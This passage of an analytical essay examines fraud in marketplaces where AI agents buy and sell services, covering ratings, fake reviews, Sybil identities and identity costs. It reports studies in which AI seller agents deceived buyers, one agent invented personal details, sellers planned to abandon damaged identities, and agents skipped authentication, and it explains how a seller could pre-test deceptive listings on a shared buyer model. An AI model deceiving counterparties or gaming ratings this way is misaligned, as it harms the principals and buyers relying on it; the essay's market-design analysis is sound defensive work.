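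Li and colleagues reduced the problem by having the agent write down the user's requirements before it searched and by giving it a tool to check its decision before it paid. Success in the large catalogue rose from 0% to 80%, while similar advice in the prompt alone raised it to only 13%. The full method took about 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing, which may be acceptable when buying a laptop but is too long for a five-cent contract summary. It also relied on the facts in the catalogue being true, because a longer search cannot expose a false claim that every source repeats.

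Buyer agents running on newer models also complete fraudulent deals. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand goods market of 100 agents in *BazaarBench*. They instructed 20 agents to exploit other traders for a week, while the other 80 ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini. When the 20 agents were sellers, both sides confirmed 33% of deals as complete despite missing or overstated goods, up from 15% under ordinary instructions. The share reached 55.5% when GPT-5.4 controlled the sellers.

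Cheating was profitable for the 20 agents, whose average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 each, with most of the increase coming from items they had never owned. The market's rules were partly to blame, because buyers could not inspect shipped goods before confirming a deal. Buyers also had only a week to learn that the market was unsafe. Still, these results are closer to those of the 16-round markets than the one-round markets, since many buyers kept completing deals that an alert person would have refused.

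### When many buyers run on one model

People make different mistakes, so a false listing that fools one shopper may not fool the next. Buyer agents that run on the same model make more similar mistakes. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes buyer agents' biases as uniform and consistent, which fits agents on one model better than agents on different ones. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels. Five of the smaller and weaker models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. Among models that compared the hotels, the average price of a booking ranged from $247 to $393 a night.

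When buyer agents share a weakness, a deceptive seller can exploit it by testing its listing in advance. Suppose each version of a false listing has a one-in-ten chance of convincing a buyer. If 1,000 buyers judge independently, each version convinces about 100 of them. If all 1,000 run on one model and respond identically, each version convinces all of them or none. A seller that tries 20 versions on its own copy of the model has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding one that works, and can then publish only that version.

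Sellers can undo the benefit of careful buying if they find a wording that buyers always accept. In the earlier contract-review example, buyers who accepted 10% of bad listings could sustain the market until 87% of listings were deceptive. With such a wording, the limit falls to 40%. No wording will convince all real buyers, because they have different instructions and memories, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. But a seller only needs a wording that works on most of the buyers that run on one popular model.

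Buyers that run on the same model may also leave a market together. In Erlei and Meub's one-round markets, either nearly all consumers bought or none did. Human buyers differ more, so they would probably leave a worsening market gradually, which would give its operator some warning. Identical buyers could keep buying until prices or complaints crossed a threshold, then all stop at the same time.

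Model updates create a similar risk. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top, and sales shifted between products. An update can also repair a weakness for every buyer at once, which no warning to human shoppers could do.

### When the principal cannot see that its agent is weak

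A principal could protect itself by replacing a buyer agent that makes bad purchases, but only if it notices that the purchases are bad. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice. In December 2025, the company had Claude agents trade personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

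The experiment shows that agents can find trading partners and agree on prices for real goods, but it shows little about fraud. The sellers were colleagues who had to hand over each item in person and would see the buyer at work afterwards. One participant asked for a friendly negotiator because "it's important to be thought of as nice". A stranger who sells contract summaries through a registry faces none of this pressure. Anthropic also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Even without a motive to cheat, one agent made up details about moving to a new home while arranging an outing with a dog.

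Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three versions in which no goods changed hands. In two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

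The participants did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

An agent's own quality is therefore hidden from the person who relies on it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that users often cannot tell whether an AI system is reliable before they commit to it. In Project Deal, participants could not tell afterwards either, because they saw the price their agent had agreed to but not the price a better agent would have obtained. A company whose buyer agent overpays for weak contract summaries has the same problem, and may let the agent keep buying for months because no single purchase looks unfair.

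## Ratings and track records

One buyer of contract summaries may never find out which ones were wrong, but thousands of buyers together will notice some of the mistakes. A rating system collects what they noticed and shows it to later buyers. This helps buyers choose, and it means sellers can lose future business if their work is poor.

### How future sales make honesty pay

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, sellers care only about money. Buyers cannot see quality before they pay, but if a seller cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and stop buying from it. Even then, a seller keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

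Suppose again that a careful contract review costs $6 to produce and is worth $10 to the buyer. At a price of $9, an honest seller earns $3 a round. A cheat sends worthless text that costs nothing, takes $9 once and never sells again. If a dollar due next round is worth δ dollars today, the honest seller's profits are worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

This is at least 9 when δ is at least two thirds, so honesty pays if the seller values the next round at least two thirds as much as this one.

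δ reflects impatience and the risk that the seller's business ends anyway. When rounds are a day apart, interest hardly matters, so a δ of two thirds means roughly a one-in-three chance each day that the seller will have no more customers. Most sellers can expect to last longer than this implies. Even on Silk Road, where half of all sellers left within about 100 days, a seller's average chance of staying another day was about 99.3%.

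The price also has to leave honest sellers a profit. At a price of p, an honest seller earns p − 6 and a cheat earns p, so honesty pays only if δ is at least 6/p. With a δ of 0.9, the price of a review must be at least $6.67. If competition pushes the price down to $6, honesty never pays. Klein and Leffler's main result is that buyers must pay more than good work costs, because a seller who cheats gives up the extra profit. Buyer agents that always choose the cheapest offer, as GPT-5.1 tended to do in Erlei and Meub's markets, can therefore remove the reward for honesty.

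A cheating seller can make more money by selling as much as possible before word spreads. Klein and Leffler show that some price will keep sellers honest unless cheating lets them expand output enormously. At 5% interest per period, this holds for increases of up to twenty times normal output. A factory could hardly exceed that, but software that returns worthless text can serve as many buyers as arrive. If a cheat fits ten rounds of sales into its last round, it takes $90 instead of $9, and honesty pays only if δ is at least 97%. The Silk Road seller did this by slashing prices just before a promotion and then vanishing. A marketplace can limit the damage by capping a seller's volume until earlier buyers have had time to complain.

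Buyers also miss some of the cheating. With a δ of 0.9 and a price of $9, an honest seller's profits are worth $30. If buyers recognize and report only one worthless review in ten, a seller that always cheats can expect to earn $47 before it loses its customers. Honesty is more profitable only if buyers catch at least 22% of the worthless reviews.

### When sellers know the end is coming

These calculations assume that another round is always possible. If everyone knows that round 60 is the last, a seller has no future sales to protect in that round and will cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to buy in round 60. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in round 59, so buyers stay away from that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so no trade takes place.

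Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, ran a market of this length with students. In each round, three buyers bid for a seller's good, and the seller chose its quality after receiving the payment. Traders could rate each other, and their scores were visible in later rounds. The students traded even though they knew which round would be the last. With ratings modelled on eBay's, they achieved 47% of the possible gains, but quality and prices fell sharply towards the end.

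Bolton and colleagues note that eBay shows no such collapse, since the site has no final day. Individual sellers do leave, however. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed the histories of eBay sellers and found that they received more negative ratings just before leaving than their average over their whole time on the site. Some may have stopped trying because they planned to leave. Others may have left because of the bad ratings, as sellers with lower reputations were more likely to exit.

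Some AI sellers will know in advance when they will stop trading, for example when a vendor plans to retire a product or its model provider announces a shutdown date. The vendor still has a reason to protect the agent's record if its next agent will inherit it. Brand names work the same way in Akerlof's account.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

Sellers with better ratings often charge more, but they may also write better listings or have better goods. To separate the effect of ratings from these differences, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with a postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. The dealer made up matched pairs of vintage postcard lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. Service was the same under every name.

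Across 198 pairs of lots, 63% of those listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under new names. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, with a plausible range of about zero to almost 20%. On a $6 contract review, that premium would be 49 cents. Under Klein and Leffler's condition, it would keep a seller honest only if the seller valued the next round at least 93% as much as the current one.

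The researchers then gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings, with comments that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, these sellers did no worse than new sellers with clean records. Buyers had good reason to be more careful. In a sample of eBay sales from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier bad mark, though the second figure rests on only seven bad ratings. At the time of the experiment, eBay's auction page showed only the net score, so buyers had to click through to the seller's profile to see complaints. A buyer agent could check the profile of every seller it considers.

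Cabral and Hortacsu found a much stronger reaction to negative ratings. Sellers' sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and affected sales far less. Unlike the postcard experiment, this comparison cannot rule out that a seller's carelessness caused both the first negative rating and the fall in sales.

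Later complaints may arrive faster for another reason. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) found that when a well-rated eBay seller gets a negative rating, other buyers become more likely to leave ratings, especially if they were also unhappy. A clean record can therefore hide complaints that buyers have not posted.

### Why almost every score was good

Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other in public, and each could see the other's rating before responding. Among more than 740,000 users with at least one rating, Bolton and colleagues found that 67% had a perfect record. Fear of retaliation helps explain this. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with their own typically did so within a day.

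Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. Many of these buyers seem to have left no feedback, so a score that counts only submitted ratings misses them. In 2015 the economists Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so that a sale with no rating counts against the seller.

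Bolton and colleagues tested two ways to stop retaliation. Under the first, neither side saw the other's rating until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The second kept the old public ratings but let buyers add a separate rating that the seller could not trace to them. In the laboratory market, the extra buyer rating raised the total gains from trade by 27%. Temporarily hiding ratings raised total gains by 16%, which could have been due to chance, and reduced the share of buyers who left a rating from about 80% to 68%.

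After the freelance site RentACoder switched to hidden ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that people began to rate more independently. eBay chose the extra buyer rating in 2007, and in 2008 it also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that the sellers with the worst ratings before the 2008 change tended to get better ratings afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. This fits with poor sellers trying harder once buyers could criticize them safely.

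### Fake reviews

A seller can also buy good ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On a typical day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. Recruits bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund from the seller. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a verified purchase.

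Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had asked for fake reviews. The number of reviews per week roughly doubled, and average ratings rose but fell back within two to four weeks. Sales also rose, though advertising or price cuts could have caused some of the increase. To separate these effects, the researchers looked at products whose sellers had bought reviews just before a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Those products got little benefit from the reviews, and comparing them with other products showed that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales.

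Amazon eventually deleted about half of all reviews of these products, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But a deletion took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already made the extra sales.

Fake reviews seem to mislead buyers about quality, although in theory they could work much like advertising if mostly good sellers bought them. A good new product has no ratings and may struggle to get its first customers, so its seller would have more to gain from a few bought reviews than the seller of a product that will soon disappoint people. In the study, however, the share of one-star ratings rose substantially after sellers stopped buying reviews, especially for young products, and buyers' complaints focused on quality. Average ratings gave buyers no warning, since these products were rated slightly higher than comparable ones when the researchers first saw them.

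*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* reports an online experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products, one better than the rest and one worse. Fake reviews made people more likely to choose inferior products, at an estimated cost of 12 cents for every dollar spent.

Fake reviews can mislead buyers and also make them doubt honest reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) separated these two effects by combining data on Amazon products with a survey of shoppers' beliefs. The shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at spotting which products had them. In the paper's model, most of the harm came from misinformation, which led people to buy worse products. Mistrust caused mistakes too, but it also made good ratings less valuable to sellers, who then competed more on price. The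 2024 draft put the net loss to consumers at about 24 cents, or 1% of the median purchase price. It estimated that fake reviews raised the price of the typical product that had them by 23 cents and lowered the price of the typical honest product by 6 cents.

Lower prices for honest products help shoppers today, but they reduce the profit margin that, under Klein and Leffler's condition, keeps sellers honest. If mistrust lasts, honest sellers have less to lose by cheating. The estimates by Gandhi and colleagues leave out this later harm because they hold fixed which sellers buy fake reviews.

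Marketplaces also have mixed motives for removing fake reviews. The 2024 draft found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed them all, because fake reviews increase sales. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that its incentives to act are still weak. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, removing fakes quietly is the worst policy for short-run revenue, because the platform loses the inflated sales without gaining shoppers' trust. The most profitable policy would be to convince shoppers that the platform polices reviews strictly while blocking only enough to make this believable. An agent registry operator who earns a fee on each sale would have the same incentive.

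### When AI agents write the ratings

Many people do not bother to leave a rating, but a buyer agent can leave one after every purchase with almost no effort. If the software does this by default, fewer ratings should go missing. An agent does not feel awkward about criticizing a seller, though it may avoid doing so if a bad rating in return would hurt its principal. Many firms will both buy and sell through agents, as many eBay users did, and a seller agent could retaliate within milliseconds. Hidden ratings would prevent this retaliation, just as they do between people.

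Judging the work is still difficult. The buyer of a contract summary can easily see that the text is fluent and arrived quickly, but not whether it is right. A rating based on fluency and speed can be high even if the summary is wrong, and Silk Road's glowing ratings had the same weakness. The company with the wrong notice period may discover the mistake a year after its agent gave the summary five stars.

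A large number of ratings can partly make up for weak checking. Suppose a careful seller of summaries makes a serious mistake in 2% of them and a sloppy seller in 20%, and buyers notice only one mistake in twenty. The careful seller then gets a bad rating on 0.1% of its sales and the sloppy one on 1%. After 100 sales each, buyers could not tell them apart. After 10,000, the careful seller would have about 10 bad ratings and the sloppy one about 100. Agents could build up such a record quickly by rating every small purchase, which people seldom do.

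Pooling ratings helps only if buyers miss different mistakes. If most buyer agents run on one model, and that model fails to detect problems in a certain kind of clause, 10,000 ratings from those agents will be no more informative about that clause than one. The record would look reliable because of its size, even though most of its ratings miss the same problems.

Comparing sellers by their ratings also works only if the ratings are real. The sloppy seller could start with 1,000 genuine ratings, 10 of them bad, and add 9,000 fake good ones. Its share of bad ratings would fall from 1% to 0.1%, the same as the careful seller's. An Amazon seller needs a person to make each fake purchase and has to refund the price, but an agent's operator can buy from itself, get the money straight back and have a language model write a different comment each time. Ling and colleagues calculated fees of about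 a quarter of a cent per x402 payment, so 9,000 fake purchases would cost about $23 in fees, which an intermediary often pays. Requiring a purchase before each rating failed to stop fakes on Amazon and offers almost no protection against agents.

Fake ratings could be very profitable, since the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested were much more likely to choose a product when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. The tests did not measure how well agents write ratings or detect false ones. A buyer agent could give more weight to raters that have bought from many unrelated sellers, but few payers on x402 have done so, and this weighting would therefore discount most honest ratings along with the fake ones.

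Even accurate records help only if sellers respond to them. In Erlei and Meub's repeated markets, letting buyers recognize individual sellers did little to stop AI sellers from cheating. But the experiment had no shared ratings, so buyers had to learn from their own purchases.

### A good record with a different model behind it

A track record describes work a seller has already done. A human seller will usually do the next job personally, but an AI seller can switch to a different model in seconds and keep the same listing, ratings and number of past sales.

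Suppose a contract-review service charges $9 per contract and has 1,000 ratings, 98% of them positive. Its model costs $6 per contract. The owner switches to a weaker model that costs $1 per contract and satisfies only 80% of buyers, but keeps the price at $9.

| Sales since the switch | Score over all sales | Score over the last 100 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 97% | 89% |
| 100 | 96% | 80% |
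| 500 | 92% | 80% |

After 100 sales, the owner has saved $500 and the lifetime score has fallen by less than two percentage points. The longer the record, the less each new complaint changes the average. A score based only on recent sales shows the change much sooner.

Dellarocas reached a related result in a model of ratings similar to eBay's, in which the site publishes how many good and bad ratings a seller received in the most recent periods. This score can keep sellers working hard most of the time, and adding older ratings or publishing the full history does not make the market more efficient. Buyer agents can read a full history far more easily than people can, but in this model this would not make sellers more honest.

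A short window is vulnerable to fake sales, because a seller needs only 100 of them to fill a 100-sale window with praise. A marketplace could show both scores and treat a gap between them as a warning. But if buyers cannot recognize the weaker model's mistakes, as with a credence good, neither score will fall, and the owner could save $5 on every sale and keep its 98% score.

A vendor may switch models in good faith, for example because the provider has retired the old version, and find out later that the new one is worse at reading contracts. Its old record then misleads buyers just as much as if the vendor had meant to cheat. A marketplace could start a new record for each model version, but dishonest vendors would avoid this by not reporting the change. Honest vendors would lose their reputation every time they upgraded, and might put off upgrades that would benefit their customers.

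## Sellers who discard one identity for another

A seller whose ratings have collapsed can close its listing and open another under a new name. A bad record therefore deters cheating only to the extent that starting again is expensive. A script can register a hundred agents while a buyer writes one complaint. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026 and describes such identities as inexpensive to create.

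AI sellers may be quite willing to abandon a damaged identity and re-enter the market under a new one. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) simulated markets in which ten GPT-4o sellers traded with ten GPT-4o buyers for ten rounds. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, about 63% showed an intention to do this. The result is weak evidence of what current sellers would do, because the question was hypothetical and the model is old.

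### One party behind many names

When new names are easy to create, one party can also pose as many at the same time. Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which deals with peer-to-peer networks, where computers owned by strangers store copies of one another's files. A user who keeps copies on five machines can still recover the file after losing four, but if one machine is using all five names, a single failure can destroy every copy. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack. A buyer agent faces the same risk when it pays a second seller to check the first one's contract summary, because both sellers may be the same party.

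A buyer without outside help can try to tell separate sellers apart by giving each one a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing to solve. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest seller can pass as 1,000 sellers. The buyer also has to test all the sellers at the same time, because otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and pass under any number of names.

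Deceivers can also exploit a rule that existing members must vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs the support of ten members, a deceiver that already holds ten names can vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a deceiver with one ordinary computer can gain extra names if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it can pass the tests of ten members under one name, then those of ten others under a second, and so on up to 100 names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible market example in which one agent registers many identities that endorse one another, and a buyer's vetting agent mistakes them for many satisfied customers.

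Douceur concluded that in any large network, some authority has to certify that different names belong to different parties. That authority is sometimes easy to overlook. For example, a network that treats every internet address as a separate machine relies on whoever assigns the addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later covered 90 papers and about eleven kinds of defence, and found no general solution.

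Registries for AI agents already have this problem. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), 81% of validly registered agents that offered a service on the Ethereum blockchain had received feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from Sybil identities. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

### Why honest newcomers pay

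A buyer who sees a new name cannot know whether its owner is a newcomer or a seller who dropped an earlier name with a bad record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how this affects honest newcomers. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see the full history of each name.

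If players cannot change names, they can achieve almost all the possible gains by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the previous round. This strategy fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be trusted as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers tolerate it. An established player then has a reason to keep the same name, because changing it would mean risking being cheated as a newcomer again.

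The dues eliminate about 5% of the possible gains if 10% of players leave each round, and about 11% if 20% leave. This matters for AI services because new models and vendors arrive constantly.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better when the population is large and a few players cheat by mistake or out of malice. For example, players could agree to welcome newcomers only if nobody cheated in the previous round, but somebody always cheats in a large market, so newcomers would never be welcomed.

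Real markets also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send cards first and hope the other would reciprocate.

### What a new identity has to cost

The contract-review example shows how large the dues must be. Suppose buyers pay established sellers $9 and newcomers $6. As before, careful work costs the seller $6, worthless text costs nothing, and a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. Buyers recognize bad work after they have paid for it and never buy from that name again, but the seller can get a new name for F dollars.

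At these values, an honest established seller's profits are worth $30 in total (from the section on ratings). An honest newcomer breaks even on its first job and is established from the next round on, so its profits are worth 0.9 × 30 = $27, minus the F dollars it paid for its name.

An established seller that cheats takes $9 and then starts again as a newcomer. If it is honest from then on, its total is 9 + 0.9(27 − F). Staying honest is at least as good if

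30 ≥ 9 + 0.9(27 − F)

0.9F ≥ 3.3

F ≥ 3.67.

A seller might instead cheat under a new name every round and never build a reputation. It collects $6 and pays F each time, which is worth (6 − F)/(1 − 0.9), or 10(6 − F). An honest newcomer does at least as well if

27 − F ≥ 10(6 − F)

9F ≥ 33

F ≥ 3.67.

The two answers agree because both cheats face the same trade-off. Each saves the $6 that careful work costs but starts the next round as a newcomer instead of an established seller. A newcomer receives a price $3 lower and must pay F for a name, so cheating doesn't pay if 0.9(3 + F) is at least 6.

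When names are free, buyers can achieve the same effect by paying newcomers less. The price of a first job would have to fall to $2.33, so an honest newcomer would lose $3.67 on it.

Names must cost more if buyers miss some of the bad work. If they catch half of it, a name has to cost $10.33. If they catch less than 22%, the cost would have to exceed $27, which is more than an honest newcomer can expect to earn, so no honest seller would enter.

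The cost of a new name must also grow with sales, because a fixed cost matters less as a seller grows. A seller that does 100 reviews a round gains 100 times as much by cheating on all of them, so its name would have to cost $367. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a more general model, in which a better reputation attracts more business. The extra business makes the reputation more valuable to keep, but it also increases what the seller can gain by cheating.

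### A used-car market with one deceiver

*Agent Bazaar*, published in May 2026, set up a used-car market to test what happens when a deceiver can replace its names at no cost. Twelve sellers offered cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. The cars came in four grades, worth between $5,000 and $50,000 to a buyer. In each round, a buyer saw up to five randomly chosen listings and could buy one car or pass. Each listing showed a description, a price and the seller's rating, but not the seller's name. After a purchase, the buyer learned the car's true grade and could vote the seller up or down. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten.

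One deceiver ran zero, three, six or nine of the 12 seller accounts. It sold only the lowest-grade cars and advertised them as better ones, in different writing styles so that the listings would not look alike. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver retired it and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8.

With three false accounts, the deceiver took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which of three models the buyers ran on. Bids fell from about ten a round with three false accounts to six with nine, but the market did not close, even though three quarters of the accounts were then false. Each honest seller still took about 15 to 27 times as much revenue as each false account. This fits the earlier calculation for buyers who reject 90% of bad listings.

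Bids may have fallen partly because there were fewer good cars to buy, not just because buyers were distrustful. The market always had 12 sellers, so raising the number of false accounts from three to nine cut the number of honest sellers from nine to three. Because these numbers were fixed, the experiment also could not show whether honest sellers would leave.

Ratings were a useful warning, but buyers did not use them consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while those of the false accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers therefore gave Gemini buyers a more sceptical prompt. It included the usual price range for each grade, a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's rating and the buyer's own past purchases.

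The researchers tested the prompt only with six false accounts. It cut the deceiver's share of revenue by roughly 30% and left the number of bids about the same. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. A small share of fraudulent sales can do this much damage because buyers gain little from honest ones. A top-grade car worth $50,000 sold for at least $42,500, so the buyer gained at most $7,500. A buyer who paid $40,000 for a car worth $5,000 lost $35,000.

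The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with rewards for detecting false sellers, buying well and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even though the number of false accounts grew from three to about seven during training. Its rate of purchases from false accounts was still 11%. The improvement was small because the untrained model was already good at the task. Only one of the 12 buyers was being trained, so it is unclear how a market full of trained buyers would behave.

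These results are tentative, because the researchers ran each setting of the market only three times and all the sellers used one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The starting rating of 0.8 helped the deceiver, because a false account with no sales looked almost as good as an honest seller. The rule for retiring accounts worked against the deceiver, however. A replacement was free and started at 0.8, so a cleverer deceiver would have switched long before an account's rating sank to 0.4.

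### Fees, deposits and slow starts

The simplest way to make names costly is to charge for them. Nobody has to judge which sellers are honest, because they all pay the same fee, and the money goes to the marketplace rather than being wasted. But a fee keeps some honest sellers out. In the example, a seller who wanted to do only two reviews would earn $2.70 at today's value and would not pay $3.67 for a name. Ling and colleagues put the median income of sellers with any sales in Coinbase's catalog at $3.96, and a $3.67 fee would take nearly all of that.

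A single fee can be too high for some sellers and too low for others. In one example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a dollar matters a hundredth as much to a rich player as to a poor one. A fee that stops rich players from cheating and starting over under a new identity would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 rounds of cooperation. In an agent registry, a fee too small to deter a large fraud ring could still keep out a student with one good tool.

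An honest seller gets its deposit back when it leaves, so a deposit costs it less than a fee of the same size. But the seller has to find the money up front and cannot use it until it leaves. Someone also has to decide which sellers have cheated and should lose their deposits, and Friedman and Resnick note that many people on the internet distrust such authorities. Gatta and colleagues study deposits that grow with a seller's volume of business, so that larger sellers have more to lose. In their model, a larger deposit makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive.

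A marketplace can also limit how much newcomers sell. Suppose established sellers do three reviews a round, while newcomers may do only one, at $6, in each of their first three rounds. Honesty then beats cheating even if names are free:

- An established seller's honest profits are worth $90. If it cheats, it takes $27 and starts again with prospects worth about $66, for a total of about $86.
- An honest newcomer's prospects are worth about $66. Cheating under a new name every round is worth $60.

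But each newcomer does six fewer reviews during those rounds, and at $4 of value per review, that loses up to $24. Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts less efficient than dues because nobody receives this lost value, whereas dues pass from newcomers to established players.

The limit should depend on sales to independent buyers. If it depends only on the age of the account, a dishonest seller can register a thousand accounts today and wait until they are old enough.

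### Proof that a person or firm stands behind an agent

A marketplace can instead tie each agent to an owner who cannot easily take on a new identity. A verification body first confirms that a company exists and gives it a digitally signed credential. The company then signs a statement that names its agent, lists what the agent may do and sets an expiry date. A buyer agent verifies both signatures before it pays. *AI Identity* (2026) describes such a chain of authorization from an agent back to a principal with legal standing. If the agent passes work to another agent, it may narrow the permissions it received but not widen them.

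"Know-your-agent" checks, named after the checks that banks make on their customers, verify who is behind an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates who is acting from how reliable the agent is. A properly registered company can still sell bad contract summaries. But with verification, complaints about one agent can be linked to the company's next agent, and a buyer with a large enough loss knows whom to sue.

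A company that replaces an agent keeps its complaint history only if the marketplace has one record per owner and applies it to all of the owner's agents. Otherwise a verified owner can still escape complaints by discarding one agent after another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a related threat, a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity, as well as owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did.

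A limit of one agent per owner would be hard to enforce or even define. Proof-of-personhood systems limit each human being to one account, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that these systems do not carry over simply to AI agents, whose uniqueness depends on their model, operator and declared capabilities. *AI Identity* notes that the same agent configuration may also run as thousands of copies at once.

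Verification reduces sellers' privacy. The checking body learns who runs which agent, and buyers may be able to link everything a company sells. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem by letting a party prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the examples of a person proving they are over 18 without revealing a birth date, and an organization proving it holds a certification without sharing internal documents. These proofs do not help honest sellers who lack the documents the checking body accepts and therefore cannot enter the market.

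A thief who steals a verified company's credentials can cheat buyers under its good record, and the company receives the complaints. Theft and renting also limit how much a cheat has to pay for a name. If verification costs an honest company $50 but a cheat can rent someone else's verified account for $2, names in the contract-review example are too cheap to keep sellers honest. Verification also helps only if buyer agents check it. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment in which AI agents occasionally agreed to skip authentication.

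### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to stop sellers from changing names while keeping their identities private. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one permanent name for a particular market. People can still trade under ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so anyone who intends to be honest takes a permanent one. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without making newcomers accept poor treatment at first or charging a fee that would keep poorer players out.

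A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a name without knowing which seller it belongs to. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The seller writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this seller has not made a request before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. The seller now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary could guess the owner of a name that appears in the market immediately, so the seller should wait before using it.

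It is difficult to decide how much trade one name should cover. A single name for all online trade would give buyers the most history, but it would also connect activities that people want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys. The scheme also fails if a deceiver can use other people's true identities to collect extra names. Friedman and Resnick, who gave the toy example, expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their identities, but a deceiver could steal them instead.

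### The case for open entry

All of these measures make it harder to become a seller. Friedman and Resnick argue that suspicion of strangers is especially harmful on the internet, because the internet's great promise is to let strangers trade with each other. In a market for AI services, a newcomer with a better model may be the best seller available on its first day. Barriers that keep it out protect established sellers from competition as well as buyers from fraud.

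Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), of the payments company Circle, also argue in *Anduin* that deposits, computing puzzles and credentials require the two sides to agree on a scheme before they trade, and that vetting by a marketplace depends on one authority and cannot keep up with the number of services. They leave names free and try to make good reputations expensive to fake.

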